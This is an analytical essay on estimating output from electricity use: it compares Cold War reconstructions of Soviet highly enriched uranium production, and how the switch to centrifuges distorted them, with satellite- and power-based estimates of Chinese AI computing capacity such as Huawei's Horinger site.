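By the end of 1987, centrifuges had done about 70 percent of all Soviet enrichment to date. An analyst who assumed that all the plants' electricity went to diffusion would have estimated about a third of the true total, even with the right figure for the electricity diffusion used per unit of enrichment. But Soviet diffusion plants also seem to have needed more electricity than American ones for the same amount of enrichment, so an analyst who assumed American efficiency would have overestimated their output. In some years the two errors would have roughly cancelled out. The US agencies' total for 1961, before centrifuges contributed much, was probably about right or a little high.

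### Rebuilding the total

Podvig worked out Soviet production from the histories of the four sites. These often compare one plant with another instead of giving a capacity, so he had to chain the comparisons. D-1, the first diffusion plant at Novouralsk, initially made about 0.178 kilograms of 75 percent enriched uranium a day, which takes roughly 0.01 million SWU a year. The whole site's output in 1957 was reportedly 100 times D-1's 1950 output, and it doubled by 1962. The first large centrifuge plant then added about 40 percent.

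An early error in such a chain of calculations affects the final total, but Podvig could check some of the steps against the number of centrifuges. For example, 40 percent of 1.8 million SWU is 0.72 million, close to the 0.7 million SWU that 700,000 centrifuges would provide at about 1 SWU each. He added up the capacity of all four sites over the years and got a total of about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987.

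Podvig then subtracted the enrichment work that did not go into weapons, estimating reactor fuel by reactor type. The 36 power reactors of the common 440-megawatt type had run for a combined 336 years by the end of 1989. He assumed that operators replaced a third of the core each year, which comes to 112 full cores, and added the 36 original ones. Those 148 cores, at 42 tonnes each, took 29 million SWU. Including these, power reactors in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland took 67 million SWU. Exports to Western Europe took 40 million, naval reactors 28.5 million and research reactors 0.5 million. That left 264 million SWU for weapon-grade uranium.

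The plants made most of this HEU from uranium already used in the plutonium reactors. That uranium contained 0.667 percent uranium-235, slightly less than natural uranium. With Podvig's average tails assay of 0.265 percent, each kilogram of 90 percent HEU takes about 211 SWU. At that rate, 264 million SWU makes about 1,250 tonnes.

Podvig puts the uncertainty at ±120 tonnes. Most of it comes from the uncertain upgrade dates, which he judges could shift the total by 20 million SWU either way. The power-reactor and naval deductions could be wrong by 7 million and 6 million. If these errors are independent, they combine to

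√(20² + 7² + 6²) ≈ 22 million SWU

or about 110 tonnes of HEU. Podvig allows another 40 tonnes for the tails assay, and √(110² + 40²) is a little under 120.

The 20 million is a matter of judgement. David Albright, who had modelled how fast the Soviet Union could build and install each generation of centrifuge, put the total through 1987 at 282 to 384 million SWU, all below Podvig's central figure. After the same deductions, Albright's range would leave enough for about 690 to 1,180 tonnes of HEU. The low end is 30 percent below Podvig's figure in SWU but 45 percent below it in HEU, because the same amount is deducted from both totals for reactors and exports.

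*Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* (Bukharin, 1996) includes Albright's range and a simpler reconstruction. Bukharin assumed that capacity rose linearly from zero in 1950 to 8.3 million SWU a year in 1962, and then linearly to 20 million in 1991. This gave him a total of 416 million SWU by the end of 1988. His total for the end of 1987, about 397 million, is almost the same as Podvig's. His HEU estimate of 1,430 tonnes is higher than Podvig's, mainly because he assumed that the plants left more uranium-235 in the tails. He thought this estimate was probably in the upper part of the plausible range.

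A 1993 statement by Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's minister of atomic energy, gives some support to a total of this size. He said that the 500 tonnes of HEU his country was offering to sell were "somewhere around 40 percent" of its reserves, which implies about 1,250 tonnes. But "around 40 percent" could easily mean 38 or 43, so the statement fits both reconstructions. Mikhailov was also presumably talking about what remained, while Podvig's 1,250 tonnes includes material that reactors and nuclear tests had used up.

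Podvig also checks whether there was enough feed for his total. It requires about 280,000 tonnes of reprocessed uranium, and he calculates that the plutonium reactors had discharged about that much. Bukharin's total requires 373,000 tonnes, and Bukharin calculates that 380,000 were available, because he thinks the reactors made more plutonium. Each total is consistent with its author's own estimate of plutonium production, so the check does little to show which total is right.

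### What the electricity would have shown

Of Podvig's 400 million SWU, diffusion produced about 120 million and centrifuges about 280 million. If diffusion took 5,000 kWh per SWU and centrifuges took one twenty-fifth of that, or 200 kWh, then diffusion used 600 billion kWh and centrifuges used 56 billion. An analyst who knew the total of 656 billion kWh and assumed it all went to diffusion would have estimated 131 million SWU, about a third of Podvig's figure.

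The estimate hardly depends on how efficient the centrifuges were. The analyst would get 148 million SWU if they used a tenth as much electricity as diffusion for the same work, 134 million if they used a twentieth, and 129 million if they used a thirtieth. Even the highest of these is 2.7 times too low. The centrifuges' share of the work matters much more than their efficiency, because they use only a small part of the total electricity in every case.

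The error was larger at Novouralsk, which switched to centrifuges early. In 1971 the site had 1.3 million SWU a year of diffusion capacity and 4.88 million of centrifuge capacity. At the same specific energies, diffusion would have drawn about 740 megawatts and centrifuges about 110. Assuming all of this power went to diffusion gives an estimate of 1.5 million SWU a year, when the capacity was 6.2 million. The estimate is too low by a factor of 4.1, or between 4.0 and 4.2 if centrifuges used from a twentieth to a thirtieth as much electricity per SWU as diffusion.

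In 1971, the estimate for all four sites combined would have been too low by a factor of only 1.8, because Seversk and Angarsk still had no centrifuges. By 1988, it would have been too low by a factor of about 5 if Angarsk had shut down none of its diffusion capacity, or about 7 if it had shut down half. After the last diffusion machines stopped, an estimate that still used the diffusion figure would have been too low by the full factor of 20 to 30.

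### Was Soviet diffusion less efficient?

These calculations assume that the analyst knew how much electricity Soviet diffusion needed. If the analyst had used the American figure instead, the estimates for the 1950s could have been far too high.

The evidence comes mainly from Novouralsk. An analyst who assumed 2,500 kWh per SWU would have calculated that the 900 megawatts or so Lowenhaupt reports for 1959 could produce 3.2 million SWU a year, enough for 16 tonnes of 90 percent HEU. Judging by Podvig's capacities for 1957 and 1962, that estimate would have been too high by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.5. If capacity rose steadily between those years, it was about 1.2 million SWU a year in mid-1959. The estimate would then have been about 2.6 times too high, and the plant would have used about 6,600 kWh per SWU.

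That inference rests on two estimates made by different people for different purposes, and either could be wrong. Podvig, for instance, derived his capacities from the chain of comparisons that starts with D-1. If Novouralsk had twice the capacity he calculated, its diffusion machines were about as good as those at a typical American plant, allowing for some losses.

A published Russian figure gives the early diffusion process's electricity use directly, and it points to better efficiency. By that figure, the process used about 600,000 kWh to make a kilogram of 90 percent HEU from 175 to 220 kilograms of natural uranium. Those amounts of feed correspond to tails assays of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, which means the kilogram took between 228 and 193 SWU. That works out to 2,600 to 3,100 kWh per SWU, close to the American level.

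The figure covers only the motors that drove the compressors, and leaves out cooling pumps, losses in the plant's wiring and everything else on the site. It also cannot describe D-1 in its first years, when the plant could not reach 90 percent enrichment, so it may apply to later, better machines or come from a design-stage calculation. But pumps and wiring would not normally double a diffusion plant's consumption, so the discrepancy remains.

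The power demand reported for Angarsk also suggests poor efficiency, which the low gas pressures in early Soviet machines would help explain. At low pressure a machine moves less uranium, so friction in its motor and bearings uses more electricity per SWU. The Soviet plants probably did need more electricity than American ones for the same work, but the evidence is too thin to show whether they needed a quarter more or twice as much.

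The table shows how much this matters. In each row, the analyst assumes that all enrichment takes 2,500 kWh per SWU, but the centrifuges actually use one twenty-fifth as much electricity per SWU as diffusion.

| True specific energy of Soviet diffusion (kWh per SWU) | Estimated total to 1987 (true figure: 400 million SWU) | Error | Estimated capacity of Novouralsk in 1971 (true figure: 6.2 million SWU a year) | Error |
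|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 131 million | 3.0 times too low | 1.5 million | 4.1 times too low |
| 3,100 | 163 million | 2.5 times too low | 1.9 million | 3.3 times too low |
| 5,000 | 262 million | 1.5 times too low | 3.0 million | 2.1 times too low |
| 7,500 | 394 million | about right | 4.5 million | 1.4 times too low |
| 10,000 | 525 million | 1.3 times too high | 6.0 million | about right |

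The lower rows are less realistic for 1971 than for the 1950s, because Soviet engineers had replaced or upgraded many of the machines by then. They do show that an analyst could reach a correct total by making two large mistakes. In general,

estimate ÷ true total = (e_d ÷ e_a) × (c_d + c_c ÷ r)

where e_d is the real specific energy of diffusion, e_a is the one the analyst assumes, c_d and c_c are the shares of the work done by diffusion and by centrifuges, and r is the number of times more electricity diffusion takes. For the cumulative total the second bracket is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 25, or 0.328, so the errors cancel when Soviet diffusion is about three times as hungry as the analyst thinks.

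The error also changes direction over time. If diffusion took 5,000 kWh per SWU throughout, an analyst who assumed 2,500 would have overestimated Soviet capacity twofold in the mid-1950s. The estimate for the four sites together would have been only 13 percent too high in 1971, but too low by a factor of about 3.5 by 1988. A check against another source in the early 1970s would have seemed to confirm the method shortly before its estimates became much too low.

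### Tails, feed and reactor fuel

Converting a total in SWU into a stock of HEU requires several other assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, with Podvig's figures for everything else. The last two rows show the effect of missing the switch to centrifuges, assuming diffusion actually used 5,000 kWh per SWU.

| Assumption | Work left for weapons (million SWU) | 90 percent HEU (tonnes) |
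|---|---|---|
| Podvig's own | 264 | 1,250 |
| Average tails assay of 0.25 percent | 264 | 1,220 |
| Average tails assay of 0.30 percent | 264 | 1,320 |
| Natural uranium as feed | 264 | 1,300 |
| Nothing for reactors, submarines or export | 400 | 1,900 |
| All electricity counted as diffusion, at 5,000 kWh per SWU | −5 | none |
| All electricity counted as diffusion, at 2,500 kWh per SWU | 126 | 600 |

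The tails assay and the feed each change the result by around 5 percent or less. When Bukharin assumed lower tails assays for both technologies, his estimate of the remaining stock fell by 11 percent, from 1,300 tonnes to 1,155, but this is still far smaller than the effect of the centrifuges. Ignoring reactors and exports raises the estimated stock by about half, an error in the opposite direction from missing the switch to centrifuges.

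An analyst who treated all the electricity as diffusion power and used the correct efficiency figure for diffusion would have estimated that the Soviet Union had produced 131 million SWU by 1987. Reactors, submarines and foreign customers had already taken 136 million, which would have left no enrichment for bombs. That impossible result would have been a useful warning that the estimate was too low. Analysts outside the Soviet Union could have done much of this subtraction, because Western governments could count the power reactors and Western utilities knew how much enrichment they had bought. The check would have worked only late in the Cold War, since power reactors and exports used little enrichment before the 1970s.

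Someone who also assumed American efficiency would have had no such warning. They would have calculated 126 million SWU for weapons and about 600 tonnes of HEU, which looks reasonable but is about half of Podvig's figure.

### Checking the agencies' figures

The agencies gave their 1954 estimates as numbers of one-megaton weapons, without the amount of uranium in each, so the totals are hard to compare with Podvig's reconstruction. Growth is easier to compare. The agencies expected the accumulated uranium-235 to grow a little under sevenfold between the end of 1953 and mid-1957. Podvig's capacities imply that total separative work grew at least twentyfold over the same period, from around 0.1 million SWU to between 2 and 3 million. The agencies therefore either overestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union had at the start or did not expect diffusion capacity to expand so fast, whatever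 weapon design they assumed.

*The Soviet Nuclear Program* gives a later figure of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade equivalent by mid-1961, which apparently comes from the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, dated 5 October 1961. Podvig gives no total for mid-1961, but his capacity figures allow a rough estimate. If each site's capacity grew steadily between the dates he gives, Novouralsk had done about 6 million SWU by then, Seversk about 5 million and Angarsk between 1 and 2 million. Together that is about 13 million SWU, enough for about 65 tonnes of 90 percent HEU. The agencies' figure is 17 percent higher, which is well within the error of such a rough estimate.

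Bukharin's straight-line reconstruction implies more than 200 tonnes by mid-1961. If that is right, the agencies' figure was about a third of the true amount. The two reconstructions agree closely on the total for 1987 but differ widely on the early years.

Podvig's estimate is probably closer to the truth. Bukharin apparently got his 8.3 million SWU for 1962 by dividing the final capacity of 20 million by 2.4, the growth factor that Russian officials reported after the transition to centrifuges. The plant histories suggest that diffusion capacity approached that level only around 1971, and Bukharin warned that a straight-line estimate might overstate the total. Electricity data would not settle which estimate is right, because 8.3 million SWU at 2,500 kWh each takes almost the same amount of electricity as 4.2 million at 5,000.

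If Podvig is right about the early years, the agencies probably did not use the American efficiency figure. If Novouralsk drew 900 megawatts from the start of 1958 to mid-1961, and the four diffusion buildings at Seversk drew 330, together they would have used about 38 billion kWh, enough to make 78 tonnes of HEU at 2,500 kWh per SWU. That exceeds the agencies' total even without Angarsk, the newer buildings at Seversk and everything the plants made before 1958. Either the agencies assumed that Soviet plants needed more electricity per SWU, or they thought the plants used less electricity than this.

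The agencies' forecast for 1966 was less accurate. They expected about 285 tonnes by the middle of that year, nearly 50% more than the roughly 195 tonnes implied by Podvig's capacities. Reaching 285 tonnes would have required an average of 42 tonnes a year, but the plants probably produced about 26. The agencies may have expected the Soviet Union to build diffusion plants faster than it did. Bukharin's figures, however, give over 400 tonnes, which would make the forecast too low.

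### Estimates from the early 1990s

By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, its use of centrifuges was public, but outsiders still disagreed about the plants' enrichment capacity. NUEXCO's estimate for 1991, which the General Accounting Office passed on to Congress, was at least 10 million SWU a year, about half of Bukharin's later estimate. NUEXCO already knew about the centrifuges, so the missed switch cannot explain the difference.

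A better explanation may be that the plants were partly idle. Bukharin writes that they were running at slightly over half their capacity in the early 1990s, so 10 million was close to their actual output. A trader who followed sales would have seen that output more easily than the unused capacity.

The official American figure that Bukharin cites from this period is the CIA's May 1992 estimate that Russia had 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000. At Bukharin's average of 15 kilograms of HEU per warhead, they would have contained about 450 tonnes. Even the reported peak of 45,000 warheads in the early 1980s would have needed only 675 tonnes. Anyone who inferred the HEU stock from the number of warheads, without any assumption about electricity, would have underestimated it by a factor of about two or more, because the Soviet Union had made far more HEU than its weapons contained.

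### How much of the error came from the missed switch?

By mid-1961 the Novouralsk pilot plant had been running for about four years at 1,500 SWU a year, enough to make roughly 30 kilograms of HEU in total. The agencies' estimate was 76,000 kilograms. Even if the small industrial unit that followed produced several times as much as the pilot plant, missing the centrifuges had no visible effect on the estimate.

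By mid-1966 centrifuges had done between about 1 and 2.5 million SWU, depending on when the first large plant opened. This was enough for 5 to 13 tonnes of HEU, or 3 to 7 percent of the total that Podvig's capacity figures imply. Missing this output would have made an electricity-based estimate slightly too low, but the agencies' forecast for that date was about 90 tonnes too high.

The factor of three applies to the 1970s and 1980s, and to a hypothetical analyst who kept counting all the electricity as diffusion power until 1987. Showing that US intelligence made an error of that size would require one of its production totals from those decades, the electricity per unit of enrichment used to calculate it, and the date when analysts learned of the centrifuges. They may have learned in time to correct the later figures, or may have stopped relying on electricity. The 1961 and 1966 figures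 are too early to show whether either happened.

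## How is Chinese AI computing capacity estimated from electricity?

Analysts can estimate a data center's computing capacity by multiplying the power that reaches its chips by the computing the chips do per watt. They can often estimate that power from satellite images, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses this method for sites in China and elsewhere.

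The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. The H100 began shipping in 2022 and can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The estimate has the same form as the one for uranium:

H100-equivalents = facility power ÷ (r × k)

where r is the ratio of facility power (what the whole data center draws) to IT power (the part that reaches the computing equipment), and k is the IT power that each H100-equivalent needs.

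### From cooling towers to megawatts

In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first identifies and counts the cooling units in a satellite image. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, uses each unit's type, floor area, and number and size of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. Power supplies and lights also give off heat, so Epoch AI divides the total cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get IT power. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most other operators, to get facility power.

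A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water capacity, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the difference depends on fan speed, which is hard to judge from a photograph.

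Epoch has found smaller errors in practice. The model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures Epoch had for comparison. Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it tuned the model on the same reference data, and most of the sites in its database are American, so the errors for Chinese sites could be larger.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. The model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size. The researchers later learned that what they had taken for cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. The model does not work for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centers above 10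 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones.

An analyst who starts from a power station or grid connection has a figure for facility power and needs to divide it by r to get IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about 1.3 as a typical value of r. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now covers have a combined 20.4 gigawatts of facility power and 15.7 of IT power, which is also a ratio of 1.3. The ratio varies from about 1.2 to 1.5, so using 1.3 everywhere would overestimate a site's IT power by at most 15 percent or underestimate it by at most 8 percent.

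All these figures are for installed capacity, the most a site could draw. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that, because of idle time and maintenance. A one-gigawatt site would therefore use 5.3 to 7 billion kWh a year, compared with 8.8 billion at full load. Estimates of installed capacity from annual electricity statistics will be 20 to 40 percent too low if they don't correct for this. The CIA had largely avoided this problem because diffusion plants ran at a steady load.

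### From megawatts to chips

Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Manufacturers usually publish a chip's own power rating, but the processors, memory and networking around it also use electricity. For servers without detailed specifications, Epoch multiplies the chip's rating by 1.74, a factor it derived from an Nvidia system. A Chinese server with a different design could need more or less power per chip than this estimate.

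The analyst also has to know which chips the building contains. Sometimes the owner discloses this, and otherwise Epoch infers it from the chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess changes the estimates of both the number of chips and the performance of each one, and no general margin of error accounts for this.

The last step multiplies the number of chips by the peak performance on the data sheet. Chips in real use perform below that peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also measures compute in H100-equivalents, but warns that memory and software are critical too. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably achieve less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

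### A one-gigawatt example

Suppose a data center has one gigawatt of facility power. Dividing by 1.3 leaves about 770 megawatts of IT power. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the site could run about 590,000 H100s. Epoch's allowance of 14 percent for IT equipment outside the AI servers would reduce this to about 520,000.

The same site has 295,000 H100-equivalents if its chips do half as much computing per watt as the H100, and 1.18 million if they do twice as much. The range is narrower, from about 420,000 to 830,000, if the chips are H100s and the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

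### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of the three zones of the campus. All three contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the North zone has far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in a given space as average equipment, so they concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left two apparently complete buildings in the South zone and two in the West. Using the cooling model, they estimated the total IT power of these four buildings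 at 286 megawatts.

A complete building can still be idle, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and the fans in other images had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth was complete by September 2026 but not yet operating, and they expected it to start by December.

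The 286-megawatt estimate holds only if every rack is full. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, adjusts for empty racks using the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, about 76 percent. This gives 170 megawatts for the three working buildings and 216 once the fourth opens. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the area's average.

Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips entered service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and estimated a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

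Uncertainty about the power explains only part of that range. If power errors follow a log-normal distribution and 80 percent are within a factor of 1.4, then 90 percent are within a factor of about 1.54. This error alone would give a range of roughly 53,000 to 125,000. The rest presumably comes from uncertainty about the chips and how full the racks are.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received about 11 percent of them. That share is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the chips are there, because Epoch used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assume.

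Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site's computing capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, from Nvidia B200 and B300 chips, and its IT power at 946 megawatts. The site has 5.6 times Horinger's power and 2.5 times its computing capacity per megawatt, so it has about 14 times the computing capacity. An analyst who applied the efficiency of Colossus 2 to Horinger's 170 megawatts would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents.

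Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle, an Amazon site for Anthropic, slightly ahead of it in IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. Cottier and Bye found only two sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### How efficient are the chips?

One of those two is in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, assuming the site uses 910Cs. That is 17 percent more computing per megawatt than at Horinger, although nearly all the chips are assumed to be the same. The 910Bs at Horinger don't explain the difference, because the building that opened there in August 2026 holds only 910Cs and is hardly more efficient. Epoch's factor for converting megawatts to computing therefore varies by at least that much for a single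 type of chip.

The table compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they do per watt of IT power. The last column repeats the one-gigawatt example for each chip.

| Chips | Basis of the figure | Trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt | H100-equivalents from 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Epoch's estimates for Horinger and Ulanqab | 0.9 to 1.1 | 370,000 to 430,000 |
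| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Epoch's projection for a new Horinger building | about 0.5 | 210,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Chip specifications plus an allowance for the server | 0.3 to 0.4 | 100,000 to 165,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.3 kW per chip, with and without other IT equipment | 1.3 to 1.5 | 520,000 to 590,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 | 2.3 | 900,000 |

Comparable figures for whole systems built with other Chinese chips are hard to find, which leaves a serious gap in estimates of the national total.

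According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that a system with 384 of Huawei's 910C chips uses 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for the same amount of computing. This supports Epoch's site estimates, which imply a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 between the 910C and Nvidia's newer chips, though the estimates may draw on some of the same power figures.

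The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia rates it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 400 watts. The range in the table reflects how much power the rest of the server might use. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, lists about 213,000 H20s at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei. Their peak computing performance would equal that of about 32,000 H100s. Some Chinese plans also include restricted chips. Tom's Hardware reported one for a cluster of about 80,000 H100s and H200s. An H200 has the same peak computing performance as an H100 but more memory.

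Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, does fewer 8-bit operations than the 910C. Epoch rates it at half an H100, partly because Huawei shrank the area of silicon that does the computing, probably so that fewer chips would have defects. The 950DT can do twice as many operations in a 4-bit format, so its ranking depends on which format an analyst counts.

The table's efficiency figure for the 950DT is less certain than the others. Epoch expects the next building at Horinger to hold 76,000 of these chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. That is almost 1.8 kilowatts per chip, more than for the larger 910C, so the projection may overstate the building's power.

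Huawei plans to double performance per chip with the 960 and again with the 970, which it expects to ship in late 2028. Better transistors will contribute little, because the manufacturing process that the 970 will probably use fits only about 20 percent more of them into the same area. Most of the gain has to come from larger or additional pieces of silicon, which also draw more power, so performance per watt will probably rise more slowly than performance per chip. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin architecture does 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

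Reports of gigawatt-scale sites in China also need to be checked against chip supply. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished such a site, equipped entirely with Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, filling the site would take about 510,000 chips, a third of the 1.5 million that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to the article, Z.ai's clusters have about 10,000 chips each, so each would use only about 15 megawatts. Much of the site's power capacity is probably meant for chips that have not yet arrived.

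DeepSeek's plans are consistent with this. According to TechNode (2026), the company intends to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs at a gigawatt-scale project in Inner Mongolia, where they would use only part of the eventual capacity. Those chips would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger has now.

### China's official total

China also publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI computing. Zhang Yunming, vice minister of industry and information technology, said at a press conference on 21 April 2026 that the total at the end of March was 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second (Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026)). The South China Morning Post reported the figure two days later.

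Converting the official total to H100-equivalents requires knowing the number format, because an H100 does half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. CGTN (2026) reports the total as 1.88 million petaflops in FP16, a 16-bit format. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the total would equal about 1.9 million H100s, or 1.7 times Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2. If the chips were all 910Cs, they would need about 3.4 to 4 gigawatts of IT power, and the whole facilities would need about 4.4 to 5.2 gigawatts.

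An analyst who mistook the total for 8-bit operations would get only 950,000 H100s. The same ambiguity affects individual sites. Tom's Hardware reported that a data center in Xinjiang with 24,000 petaflops was said to equal about 12,000 H100s, which is right for 8-bit operations. If local officials were counting in FP16, the unit used for the national total, it would equal about 24,000. Nvidia also normally quotes performance "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the number on the data sheet but doesn't help with most work. Any operators who reported that number would have inflated the total.

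Comparing the total with supercomputer rankings is even more misleading, because the Top500 list measures how fast single machines solve a problem in 64-bit arithmetic, while the official total adds up AI computing across the country in a much less demanding format. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of the South China Morning Post story, notes that China's fastest machine on the list had less than 0.1 exaflops, compared with 1.8 for the American leader, El Capitan. However, China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines.

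Older Chinese totals used other definitions. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that a government project once aimed for 300 exaflops of national capacity in 2025, counted in 32-bit operations. A Chinese index translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 2021 totals of 140 exaflops for the country's computing infrastructure and 202 exaflops for a broader measure. The index presents the broader measure alongside six years of shipments of general-purpose and AI servers.

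Regional figures allow a rough test of the current definition. China Daily reported that the data centers of Hohhot and Ulanqab had about 273 exaflops of intelligent computing power in May 2026. That equals 276,000 H100s if the figure is in FP16, or 138,000 if it is in an 8-bit format. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Hohhot and the VNET site in Ulanqab together had the equivalent of 164,000 H100s that month. This suggests the figure is in FP16, since the two sites alone would exceed the 8-bit total for the whole cluster, while the FP16 total leaves room for the area's other data centers. Epoch's margins of error are too wide to prove it.

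The official total has also grown faster than Huawei's output can explain. It was 1,053 exaflops in September 2025, according to China Daily. It then rose by 829 exaflops in six months, equivalent to about 840,000 H100s. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to at most 610,000 H100s even if all were 910Cs. The rest could have come from imported Nvidia chips and other Chinese chips, or the ministry may have started counting data centers it had previously left out.

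## Could a change in chip efficiency mislead analysts in the same way?

A change in chip efficiency could mislead analysts in the same way, though probably on a smaller scale. An analyst who keeps using an old figure for chip efficiency could underestimate China's computing capacity by a factor of two to five within a few years. An error by a factor of 20 or 30 would take much longer to build up, and outsiders know far more about commercial chips than the CIA knew about Soviet centrifuges. For now, analysts are more likely to overestimate China's capacity, because Chinese chips generally do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

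### What the two cases share

Analysts can observe the power supply of an enrichment plant or a data center from outside, but they have to infer what the equipment does with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Epoch AI could tell the difference at Huawei's Horinger site from the amount of cooling, but it still had to infer the type of chip from sales.

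An operator can also change the equipment without changing the building. Novouralsk put centrifuges into its old diffusion halls, and a data center owner can replace one generation of servers with the next. The new servers would be even harder to detect from electricity use, because centrifuges eventually cut Soviet consumption, whereas a company that has paid for a grid connection and cooling will usually try to use their full capacity. If Huawei replaced the chips at Horinger with ones four times as efficient and kept drawing the current 170 megawatts, the site would go from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 324,000. Other signs might reveal the change, since some of the newest chips need liquid cooling.

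Old conversion factors can also persist, especially once a rule relies on them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers drawing more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, might have to register with a regulator. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 1-megawatt site built three years later could hold the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s without having to register.

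In the 1950s, before centrifuges mattered, using the American efficiency figure would probably have made Soviet output look about twice as large as it was. Similarly, applying the efficiency of Nvidia's newer chips to a site full of Huawei's 910Cs today would overstate its computing power by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5.

### How fast chips improve

At 1.6 times a year, chips take more than six years to match the 20- to 30-fold gain from diffusion to centrifuges.

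That growth rate is a 2024 figure, and progress since then has been uneven. Nvidia's B200 and B300 systems do about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much 8-bit computing per watt as H100 systems. They arrived a little over two years after the H100, so efficiency improved only about 1.2 to 1.3 times a year. If the 5.4-fold gain that Nvidia claims for its new Rubin architecture holds for the same kind of arithmetic, the average improvement since the H100 would be about 1.7 times a year, with most of the gain coming from Rubin.

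| Improvement per year | Error after three years with an old figure | Years until the error is 20-fold | Years until it is 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.0 times too low | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| 1.6 times | 4.1 times too low | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 1.7 times | 4.9 times too low | 5.6 | 6.4 |

These errors are calculated for a site where every chip is new. They are also based on the world's best chips, and China's own chips are improving from a lower level. Huawei's planned 970, due in late 2028, would do only about twice as much 8-bit computing per watt as the 910C, even if it drew no more power than Epoch AI expects the 950DT to draw. An analyst who still assumed 910Cs in 2028 would then underestimate the 8-bit computing capacity of a site full of 970s by a factor of about two.

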